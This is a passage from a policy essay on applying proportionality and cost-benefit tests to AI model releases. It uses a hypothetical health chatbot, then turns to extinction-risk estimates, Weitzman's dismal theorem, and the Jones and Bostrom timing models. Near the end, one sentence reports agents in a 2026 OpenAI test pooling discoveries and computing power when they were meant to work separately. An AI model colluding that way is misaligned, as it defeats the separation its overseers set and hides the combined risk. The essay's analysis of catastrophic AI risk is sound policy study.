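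| | People who get timely treatment because of it | People harmed by its bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Restricted version | 18,000 | 200 |
| Difference | 2,000 | 800 |

The table counts only differences from a year without the chatbot, so the 20,000 do not include anyone who would have seen a doctor in time anyway.

Timely treatment is a specific benefit, but proving it would take a large pilot. If the company gave each version to 100,000 people, the full one should help about 200 of them and the restricted one about 180. Chance could easily produce a gap of 20. The difference in harm would be somewhat easier to detect, with the full version harming about ten people and the restricted one about two. The company might therefore learn that the full version is more dangerous before learning that it is more useful.

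The result of the necessity step depends on how well an alternative has to work. If it must be equally effective, the restricted version falls short by 2,000 people, and the full version passes. If it only needs to be adequate, an authority could reasonably decide that 90% of the benefit is enough. The full version then fails, and the authority never weighs the 2,000 against the 800.

As with the lead chromate pigments, the adequacy standard seems better suited, because under the other standard the full version would count as necessary even if the restricted version helped 19,999 people. The adequacy standard's weakness is that someone has to decide what is adequate, and the 2,000 people who miss out may reasonably object.

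Delay requires a similar comparison. If the company withheld both versions for six months to run more tests, about 10,000 people would miss timely treatment. If it released the restricted version and withheld only the full one, about 1,000 people would miss timely treatment and about 400 would avoid harm. A company that describes delay as a choice between its best model and nothing may be overstating tenfold the number of people who would miss timely treatment.

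### Weighing 2,000 against 800

If the full version passes the necessity step, the next step is to weigh its benefits against its harms. The restricted version would already provide most of the benefit, so the relevant figures are the differences between the two versions. Choosing the full version helps 2,000 more people and harms 800 more, or 2.5 people helped for every one harmed. It does more good overall only if the average additional victim loses less than 2.5 times what the average additional beneficiary gains. The company may cite the full version's overall ratio of 20 people helped for every one harmed, but that ratio includes benefits the restricted version would also provide.

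The company cannot tell from the figures whether that is so. Earlier treatment may prevent a lasting disability or only help someone feel better a week sooner. Halving the dose of a heart drug on bad advice may cause a stroke or only a few days of dizziness. The company would have to study how serious the cases on each side are, and then judge whether it is worse to injure someone than to fail to cure them.

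The estimates may also be wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures instead of one best guess. If bad advice were three times as common as expected, the full version would harm 3,000 people and the restricted one 600. The full version would then help 2,000 more people than the restricted version but harm 2,400 more. The restricted version would still help 30 people for every one it harmed. Unless the company has strong evidence that the extra harms are mild and its estimates are accurate, it should release the restricted version.

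### When the victims are not the beneficiaries

If every user had the same chances, the choice would be easier to defend. The full version would give each user an extra 1-in-5,000 chance of timely treatment and an extra 1-in-12,500 chance of harm. A well-informed person might accept those odds, as patients with multiple sclerosis accepted natalizumab.

But the chances may be very unequal. Suppose the questions about drugs account for 1,500 of the extra people helped and 200 of those harmed, while the questions about babies account for 500 of those helped and 600 of those harmed. The full version is then good for adults who ask about their own drugs and bad for babies. The total of 2,000 helped against 800 harmed doesn't show this, because the adults' gains offset the babies' losses.

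This suggests a third version, which answers questions about drugs but refers parents of babies to a nurse. It would help 19,500 people and harm 400. Compared with the restricted version, it helps 1,500 more people and harms 200 more, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. A company that compares only the two versions it has already built would miss this option, so the necessity step should include a search for versions that remove the worst of the harm. The separate figures are another reason to drop the baby questions, since the advice harms more babies than it helps and no benefit to adults makes that acceptable.

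A baby also cannot opt out, because the parent decides whether to consult the chatbot and the baby bears the consequences. Neither can a patient who has never heard of the chatbot but waits longer for an appointment because its false alarms have filled the surgery. An opt-out does not protect these people, so an authority would have to represent them, and the safeguards would have to work without anyone's cooperation, as a referral to a nurse does.

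Compensation can make an unequal distribution somewhat fairer. A charge of €1 per user would raise €10 million a year, enough to pay €10,000 to each of the full version's 1,000 victims or €50,000 to each of the restricted version's 200. Compensation would help most with harms from which people recover, and it would work only if victims could show that the chatbot's advice caused the harm.

### Models without a single purpose

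The example was manageable because the chatbot only gave health advice. People also ask general-purpose assistants for health advice, and those assistants write software and draft letters too. Novelli and colleagues point out that nobody can foresee which rights and values a system will affect without foreseeing what it will be used for.

Ferrigno and colleagues respond by working through scenarios, moving from a broad area such as law enforcement to particular uses such as facial recognition. The developer usually knows enough to begin. Even when a model has no settled use, the EDPB expects its developer to know something about its context, such as its expected functions and whether the company will sell it to others. But the list will never be complete, and users will find uses that nobody thought of.

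Each use that can be separated from the others should have to pass the test on its own. The developer could, for example, refer questions about babies to a nurse without making the assistant any worse at programming. If the test added all the uses together, an assistant that saves programmers millions of hours would have such large benefits that 800 injured patients would hardly affect the total.

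A licence can make the same separation. Malgieri and Pasquale discuss software that can detect signs of Parkinson's disease from tiny tremors in how someone moves a computer mouse. They would license it to healthcare providers for early diagnosis and forbid it to companies that would use the result to discriminate, as an insurer might. Separating uses this way works less well when a harmful use and a beneficial one require the same answer. A worried parent and a poisoner might both ask which household chemicals react dangerously, and the model often cannot distinguish them.

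### The developer holds the evidence

Only the company can easily find out how many people its chatbot helps or harms, and it wants to release the full version. It could count every recommended doctor's visit as a success, or stop looking for harm after the first few weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a real case in which a developer also judged uncertain evidence about its own product. Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would show Claude Opus 4 had reached a dangerous level of capability, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. The decision was cautious, but Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted them and chose the safeguards itself.

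If the developer bore the burden of proof, it would gain nothing by not looking for harms. Outsiders would also need access to the raw results, because a selective summary could still make a dangerous version look acceptable.

Reports after release cannot replace a controlled pilot. At Lehner and Yeo's illustrative discovery rates, an authority relying on such reports would learn of 800 of the full version's 1,000 victims but only 200 of the 20,000 people it helped. It would see four victims for every beneficiary and might ban a chatbot that does far more good than harm.

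*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that proportionality also limits what evaluations an EU regulator may demand of developers. A regulator could probably justify requiring a pilot with hundreds of thousands of people for a health chatbot, but hardly for an app that suggests recipes. It is still unsettled how much evaluation the law allows regulators to demand in practice.

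### "Someone else will release it"

Suppose a rival already offers an unrestricted health chatbot. The company may argue that restricting its own is pointless, since the parents of sick babies will ask the rival instead. If an authority accepted this without evidence, the necessity step would never stop a release, because a company could make the same argument against any safer design.

The argument is sometimes correct. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that a model adds very little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But the paper also finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with what already exists, so developers often lack the evidence to support the argument.

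In the example, how much harm the restriction prevents depends heavily on how many users would leave. If 30% switched to a rival identical to the full version, the two products together would harm about 440 people, compared with 1,000 if the company had released the full version. The restriction would still prevent more than half the harm. This assumes that the people who leave are typical users. If they are mainly parents of babies, more of the harm would occur on the rival product and the restriction would prevent less.

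The company has a better case if the rival is more dangerous. Suppose the rival's chatbot would harm 3,000 of every 10 million users, and that nobody would switch to it if the company released its full version. The restriction would increase total harm if more than about 29% of users left for the rival. An authority could accept this argument if the company named the rival product, measured its danger and used a pilot to show how many people would switch. The exception should end when the rival's product becomes safer.

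Two companies can also each use the argument by pointing to the other's unrestricted chatbot. Both chatbots then stay unrestricted, although each company might accept a restriction that applied to both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the clauses that let developers take competitors' safeguards into account, because these clauses tie safety standards to industry practice instead of the absolute level of risk. An authority with power over the whole market could remove this excuse by imposing the same restriction on every company in it.

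Anthropic used the competitor argument to justify dropping its unilateral commitment to stop, but it accepts much of this. Its policy states that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. Until then, a company that invokes its rivals should at least publish the absolute risk of its model alongside the risk it adds. Otherwise, ten developers could each truthfully report that their model added almost nothing to a danger that was already intolerable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, and considers such candour the key aim of its risk reports.

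### Which releases suit the test

The adapted test is most useful for a model with a defined use, effects that a pilot can measure and a developer that can still change or withdraw it. Examples include a health chatbot, a maths tutor and a program that ranks emergency calls. A hiring tool is harder to assess because the employer gains while rejected applicants bear the consequences of its errors. But the applicants are an identifiable group, and an authority can compare the tool's mistakes with those of human recruiters.

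The test only partly suits a general-purpose assistant that runs on its developer's servers. An authority can examine the uses that the developer can separate, such as medical advice, and require changes to one without banning the rest. The test suits a model with published weights even less, because restrictions on the model would not last and no pilot can represent everything that people will do with it.

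The test also works only for harms that happen often enough to count. We could estimate the rate of bad advice from the few cases in a pilot of the health chatbot, but we couldn't estimate the risk of a pandemic this way because pandemics are too rare.

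## Catastrophic risk: uncertain probabilities and stakes without limit

Weighing the risk of human extinction against a model's benefits requires assigning a number to an event that has never happened. Alexy's weight formula seems suited to this because it has one term for the seriousness of a harm and another for the quality of the evidence.

### Extinction in the weight formula

Suppose a new model would speed up the search for medicines, but some virologists fear that it could also help someone build a virus that kills everyone. An authority wants to block the release. This would cost patients a moderate benefit, which scores 2, and the evidence for that benefit is reliable, which scores 1. Extinction gets the highest score for harm, 4. The virologists have little evidence, but their fear is not evidently false, so its reliability is 1/4. Lives and health are at stake on both sides, so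 the abstract weights are equal and cancel out:

W = (2 × 1) / (4 × 1/4) = 2

Since W is above 1, the benefit prevails and the authority may not block the model.

Extinction counts for so little here because the scale stops at 4. On Alexy's three grades, the end of humanity scores the same as calling a paraplegic officer a "cripple". His nine-step scale goes up to 256, the value he already gives one person's life sentence. On that scale, extinction counts for 256 × 1/4 = 64, and a mid-range moderate benefit for 16. W is then 1/4 and the authority may block the model, although nothing about the virus has changed. If the medical benefit were serious instead of moderate, it would score 128 and outweigh the risk again.

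The reliability term is also a problem, because its lowest value, 1/4, applies to every fear that is not evidently false, whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten million. The authority could use an estimated probability instead. But if the scale for harm still stopped at 4, a 5% chance of extinction would count for only 0.2, and even a light benefit would outweigh it five to one.

Removing the cap would make the formula unusable if extinction counts as infinitely bad, because any probability of extinction above zero would make the expected harm infinite and W zero. The authority would have to block even a recipe app, since nobody can prove that it adds nothing to the risk of extinction. Blocking a model might also lead to extinction, since the model could have helped to stop a natural pandemic. The expected harm would then be infinite whether the authority blocked the model or allowed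 it, and the formula could not give an answer.

If a balancing test caps the amount of harm it counts, an ordinary benefit can outweigh the end of humanity, but if it has no cap, extinction outweighs everything. A usable calculation has to treat extinction as an enormous but finite harm and multiply it by its probability.

### One chance in 8,000

Suppose the model's benefits are worth $1 trillion and a human life is worth $1 million. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, a loss of $8 quadrillion. The release breaks even when the probability of extinction is $1 trillion / $8 quadrillion, or 1 in 8,000. The authority should block the release if the probability is 1 in 1,000, since the expected loss is then $8 trillion, but the release looks worthwhile at 1 in 100,000, where the expected loss is $80 billion.

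The value of a life is disputed. US agencies use about $10 million, and if everyone's life counted for that much, the release would break even at a 1 in 80,000 chance of catastrophe. But people disagree about the probability of catastrophe by much more than a factor of ten.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. The median researcher saw a 5% chance of something like human extinction, or 10% under one of the four wordings of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance. Its own model uses 15% because it also counts disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance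 that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents more recent figures from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years of some starting date. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

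| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe that killed exactly a tenth of humanity would take 800 million lives, a loss valued at $800 trillion. Against a benefit of $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 1 in 800, or 0.125%. The median expert's figures for 2030 imply an expected loss of $640 billion if progress is slow, which is less than the benefit, and $8 trillion if progress is rapid, which is more.

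These estimates also cover AI as a whole, but the authority has to decide about one model. If that model accounted for a hundredth of the 1% risk, the expected loss would fall to $80 billion and the release would pass again. Nobody knows how to divide the risk among models, so each side can defend a share that gives the result it wants.

More forecasting may not settle the dispute. Election forecasters can learn from their mistakes, but humanity's survival until 2100 would be consistent with an extinction risk of either 5% or 0.01%. The panel's forecasters also disagreed about how people would react, with some expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before deaths reached 10% of the population. Their forecasts for smaller harms were less extreme. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and such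 events would at least provide experience to learn from.

### The dismal theorem

An authority that can't choose between the estimates might average them. Suppose it gives a 99% chance to an optimist's estimate that the risk of extinction is 0.01%, and a 1% chance to a pessimist's estimate of 10%. The weighted average is about 0.11%, nearly nine times the break-even point. The authority would have allowed the release on the optimist's estimate alone, but a 1% chance that the pessimist is right is enough to stop it.

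The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that the worst possibilities can entirely determine the result of a calculation. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) focuses on global warming, but the argument applies to any catastrophe whose size nobody can limit in advance.

To estimate how bad the future could be, we have to use a limited record to work out how widely outcomes vary. We would expect a safe world to go a century without a catastrophe, but a dangerous world could also do so by luck. More years without a catastrophe make it less likely that our world is dangerous, but they never rule it out. Once we allow for both possibilities, we have to assign extreme outcomes a higher probability than we would if we knew the world was safe. That probability also falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse, which statisticians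 call a fat tail.

The calculation also depends on how much more an extra dollar is worth to people when they are poorer. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma), and the higher it is, the faster a dollar gains value as people get poorer. If γ is 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time everyone's consumption halves. If consumption fell to a half, a quarter or an eighth of today's level, an extra dollar would be worth 4, 16 or 64 times as much as it is now.

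To decide how much to give up today for the sake of those futures, we multiply each one's value by its probability and add up the results. Each future is an eighth as likely as the one before it in the thin-tailed case below, and half as likely in the fat-tailed case.

| Consumption | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: product | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: product |
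|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1/10 | 0.4 | 1/10 | 0.4 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1/80 | 0.2 | 1/20 | 0.8 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1/640 | 0.1 | 1/40 | 1.6 |

If we continue the table through worse and worse futures, the thin-tailed products never add up to more than 0.8. The fat-tailed products keep doubling, so their sum has no limit. By the fat-tailed calculation, a society should give up almost anything today to be slightly better off in the worst futures. The two cases differ mainly in events so rare that nobody has good data on them.

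William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but that the theorem needs special conditions. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) concludes that these conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. In the example, the sum would be finite if each future were less than a quarter as likely as the one before. It would also be finite if the losses had an upper limit, and people's losses can't grow once everyone is dead.

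This reply removes the infinity but not the practical problem. If the losses in the fat-tailed case stop when consumption reaches 1/32 of today's level, the products add up to about 12. If they stop at 1/1,024, the total is about 409. The choice of where the losses stop therefore largely determines the answer. For AI, the natural limit is the death of all 8 billion people now alive, but that limit holds only if people not yet born don't count.

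### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Counting future people can greatly reduce the extinction risk that a model's benefits would justify. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls a 2013 claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Existential risk includes extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. The claim requires at least 10 quadrillion future lives to be at stake. If each of these is worth $1 million, a model with benefits of $1 trillion breaks even at a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction, and no test could show that a model's risk is below that.

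In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if you multiply the number of lives by the probability that he is telling the truth, and your doubts don't grow as fast as his promises, he can make handing over the wallet look like the right choice by promising to save enough lives. Philosophers call a decision method fanatical if a tiny chance of something vast can always outweigh a certain, ordinary good.

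A fanatical release test would be easy to manipulate. Opponents could block any model by describing a large enough disaster, and developers could justify releasing it by describing a large enough benefit.

One way out is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. This would stop the mugger, but a risk just above the cut-off would count in full while one just below it would be ignored, which is hard to justify when nobody can measure either. Another is to limit how much good or bad any outcome can contain. But once the numbers are large enough, saving another billion people would add almost nothing, and the limit is as arbitrary as the cut-off.

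Neither problem justifies dismissing most AI researchers' estimates. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than 5%. Fanaticism becomes a problem when an authority has to judge one model's share of the risk, which may be tiny and which nobody can estimate well.

### What economic growth is worth in extinction risk

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), avoids infinite stakes by asking how much risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In the paper's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the expected loss from that risk is smaller than the gain from 10% growth, which is true until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what an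 average person consumes in a year.

As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The speed of this change depends on γ. If γ is 1, a year of life reaches the value of ten years' consumption only when people are 55 times as rich as they are now. That takes 40 years, and the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk of extinction. Jones uses 1% and 2%, figures he calls "completely made up". The results above assume 1%. If the risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all, whichever of these values γ has.

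His richer model calculates the highest one-off risk of extinction at which using the AI is still worthwhile, without requiring an estimate of the actual risk. In the model, AI may bring growth of 10% a year or, in the most extreme case, infinite consumption immediately. It may also halve the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
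|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth, because there is a limit to how much good money can do. Longer lives do not lose value in this way, and they are in the same units as the risk, since both concern survival. Halving the death rate therefore raises the acceptable risk far more than unlimited wealth does.

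If γ is 1 or less, the prospect of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this fanaticism about the benefits unappealing, and it is one reason to prefer the lower rows of the table.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

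Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI will arrive anyway, and his results are steadier. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. Under his baseline assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output each year on reducing the risk, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. He also tried many combinations of assumptions, and in most of them the country should spend at least 1% of output a year, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that barely reduces it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that avoiding even an almost negligible long-run risk can be worth a substantial share of consumption.

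An authority could therefore justify requiring much more safety work without knowing whether the risk is 0.5% or 2%. Deciding whether to permit the technology is harder, because the median researcher's risk estimate of 5% is just above the 4.9% maximum in Jones's table for fast growth when γ is 2. If γ were slightly lower, or AI saved even a few lives, the answer would change from no to yes.

### Objections to Jones's models

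Jones acknowledges that his growth models have several omissions. They only allow society to use the AI or not, but it could also invest in safety or wait until the danger is lower. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) extended the analysis to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 revealed that an error in the code had hidden cases in which pausing was the best choice.

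The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are the same for someone who considers only their own risk of death. Many people still think extinction is worse, because it leaves nobody to recover, remember or have children. Jones accepts that this intuition could justify lower limits.

The models also leave out the necessity question. Longer lives account for most of the acceptable risk, but Jones compares a dangerous AI that extends life with no such AI. If a narrower system for medical research could provide most of those extra years with far less danger, the 29% would be irrelevant. An authority would have to compare the two systems, as the company with the health chatbot had to compare its full and restricted versions.

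### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom (2026), who did much to make existential risk a serious subject, offers an argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for accepting a good deal of that risk to develop AI far more capable than humans. He objects to comparing this development with Russian roulette and prefers to compare it with a risky operation being considered by a patient who has a fatal heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will eventually die unless someone learns to prevent it.

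His simplest calculation counts only the years that living people can expect. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. If success brings only 20 extra years, so that people have 60 years left, the limit is 33%.

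Even 33% is far above the median researcher's estimate. Bostrom also asks how long to wait, because a risk worth taking now may still be worth reducing first. In his model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, so waiting another year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than that.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. A year's delay lowers the risk to 18%, so the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%. That relative gain of 2.5% is about equal to the loss from deaths during the year, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, each year of research lowers it by more, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

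People who value the near future more should wait longer, because most of the extra centuries are far away. If the danger stays at 50%, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately when all years count equally, but never to launch when each year counts for 3% less than the one before. Even with that discount, an immediate launch is best if life after it would be twice as good.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He also considers a policy of launching when safety tests go well and waiting when they don't. This policy is better than fixing a date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

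He does not present any of this as a policy recommendation. Nobody fully controls the timing, and a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or to the military. Such a pause could also become permanent, and then nobody would get the benefits.

### Whose interests the calculation counts

Critics often object that Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of what is at stake because it gives no weight to future generations, who were central to his earlier work. One commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, in which case we would probably not exist.

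Bostrom replies that he does not regard this perspective as the whole truth, and that working out what one moral view implies is useful even to people who hold several. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but an authority that used the 97% figure as a limit would be adopting that one view for everybody.

Living people also want things that a count of years leaves out. Jan Kulveit, another participant in the discussion, mentions wanting one's children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. Those two concerns may well cancel out, but he leaves the wish for humanity's survival to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not written.

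It is unclear how strong that wish is. A defender of Bostrom's approach cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Häggström thinks that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half of AI researchers, who presumably know what the technology could achieve, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

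Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but the people launching the AI would be deciding for everyone. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom says his analysis only informs the choice, whoever ought to make it. His results show that old and sick people gain most from an early launch, while young and healthy people have less to lose by waiting. Who decides therefore matters, because the two groups' interests conflict and an average over everyone hides this.

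The comparison with surgery also assumes that no gentler treatment is available. Bostrom considers a case in which we become confident that medicine will slow ageing by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for safety research to reduce the danger to a minimum, since no more people would die during that wait than during a wait of less than ten years at present.

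## Catastrophic risk: irreversible harm and decisions that add up

Even if forecasters agreed on the probability that a new model would cause a catastrophe, an authority weighing that risk against the model's benefits would be using a method that works best when people can correct its mistakes.

### No one left to correct the mistake

A balancing test doesn't have to be right the first time. A higher court can overturn a wrong ruling about hallway cameras, regulators can withdraw a medicine, and compensation can make up for some of the harm done in the meantime. People can accept two careful judges reaching different results because a bad result need not last. After extinction, nobody could appeal, withdraw the model or pay compensation, so much of the reason for tolerating a balancing test's errors would no longer apply.

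The American legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes narrow court rulings as a way of preserving flexibility. A judge who decides only the case at hand leaves others unsure of the law but later judges free to decide differently. That freedom helps little if the first decision has already destroyed what the dispute was about.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the value of keeping a choice open. Sunstein retells their example of a redwood forest. Loggers who spare the forest this year can still fell it next year, but once they fell it, they cannot restore it. If people may soon learn how valuable the forest is, sparing it for now has extra value, called option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road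 through the forests around Paris and proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to publish a model's weights, which nobody can take back once they are out. Suppose publishing them would bring €10 million of benefits in the first year and €90 million afterwards. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, which would cause €700 million of damage after the first year. A year of testing would show whether it has that ability.

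| Choice | Calculation (€ million) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 90 − 10% × 700 | 30 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |
| Test for a year, then publish if safe | 90% × 90 | 81 |
| Wait a year without testing, then publish | 90 − 10% × 700 | 20 |
| Test while running it on the company's servers, and withdraw it after a year if dangerous | 10 + 90% × 90 | 91 |

If a cost-benefit study compared only publishing now with never publishing, publishing now would be the better choice, but testing first is worth €51 million more than publishing now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines the value of waiting as this gain over the better immediate decision. Waiting without testing loses €10 million, because the company learns nothing. Waiting also has no advantage if the company can keep the model on its own servers and withdraw it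 in time.

In a balancing test, an authority could therefore count the loss of option value against any release that nobody can undo. Estimating how much the tests would reveal is difficult, however, and the correction may be modest. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

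Delay causes permanent losses too. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way, and that many environmental decisions have irreversible costs on both sides. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but a country that replaces its power stations can't get that money back either. Bostrom argues that if AI is delayed, people may die waiting for medical breakthroughs. Sunstein concludes that the decision depends on how likely and how large the losses on each side are, so the authority would have to go back to weighing them.

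For the patients who die waiting, the loss is as final as extinction would be. But the survivors can recognise that the delay was a mistake and end it, which saves later patients. Extinction leaves nobody to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to give delay some preference, as long as someone is able to end it. If a pause could become permanent, as Bostrom fears, the preference is much less justified. The argument also leaves open how many patients' lives the ability to correct a mistake is worth.

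### A thousand small risks

Suppose an authority approves a series of models that each carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, because each one's benefits seem to justify that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% after 100 releases (1 − 0.999^100) and 63% after 1,000. At one release a week worldwide, 1,000 releases would take about 19 years. The authority might reach that level of risk without making any single decision that looked reckless.

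Benefits add up as well as risks, but a thousand models that are each judged worth their own risk are worth the combined risk only if each brings new benefits. Suppose the first model could find drugs that save 100,000 lives, and the second would find mostly the same drugs. An authority that compares each model with having no model counts the same patients twice, although the second model adds its own risk. It can avoid this by comparing each model with what people already have. It would still have to give the risk of death more weight as people became richer, because in Jones's economic models richer people have more to lose by dying, so a risk worth taking for the first model may not be worth taking for the hundredth.

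But the risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models of this kind are dangerous and a 90% chance that they are harmless. If they are dangerous, each release carries a 1% risk. The average risk per release is still 0.1%, but the total risk cannot exceed 10%, however many models are released.

| Number of releases | Risk if independent | Risk with this common cause |
|---|---|---|
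| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

With the common cause, the total risk can never exceed 10%, because in the other 90% of cases the models do no harm, however many are released. Past releases also become evidence about future risk. After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the chance that these models are dangerous falls from 10% to about 4%, and the next release carries a risk of about 0.04%.

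Some evidence suggests that AI failures have common causes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* connects security breaches at three AI laboratories to a single vendor of safety tests. Common causes may make the total risk smaller than it would be if the risks were independent, but they also make several companies' safeguards more likely to fail at once.

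Released models can also make one another more dangerous. In a test at OpenAI in 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately pooled their discoveries and computing power. If released models did this, the thousandth could work with 999 others and might carry far more than a 0.1% risk. The authority would underestimate the total risk if it assessed each model alone.

### Whether a shared risk budget would help

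A risk budget sets a limit on total risk, and each decision uses up part of it. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes one for a single AI system, with separate limits on the risk from its datasets, hardware and models. The total can stay within the budget even if one part exceeds its limit, as long as another part leaves enough unused. The paper also requires the budget to cover any amount by which the risk of the whole system exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts.

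An authority could extend this idea to a whole industry. With a risk budget of 1%, it could approve about ten models that carry a 0.1% risk each, or 100 that carry 0.01%. The developer of an eleventh model at 0.1% would have to make it safer or wait, whatever the model's benefits. The authority would weigh benefits only to decide which models to approve within the budget, so it might approve a model that designs vaccines before one that writes advertisements.

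The period a risk budget covers matters as much as the percentage. If companies used all of a 1% annual budget every year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would again be about 63%, so the budget would have to shrink over time or cover a much longer period. Running published weights would keep using up the budget for as long as anyone did it, whereas a company that withdrew a model from its servers could give back the unused part.

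Someone would also have to divide the budget. Allocating it first come, first served would reward companies for rushing, and an auction would favour the models with the highest expected profits. A European budget would not limit releases in America or China, although a catastrophe that began there could kill Europeans too.

All this requires risk figures that authorities can compare across companies. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the field still lacks consistent criteria for accepting risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests a substitute modelled on banking rules that weight a bank's assets by risk. This measure combines the computing power used to train a model with scores for how independently the model can act and how many users and systems it can affect. The result would determine what safety buffers the developer needs.

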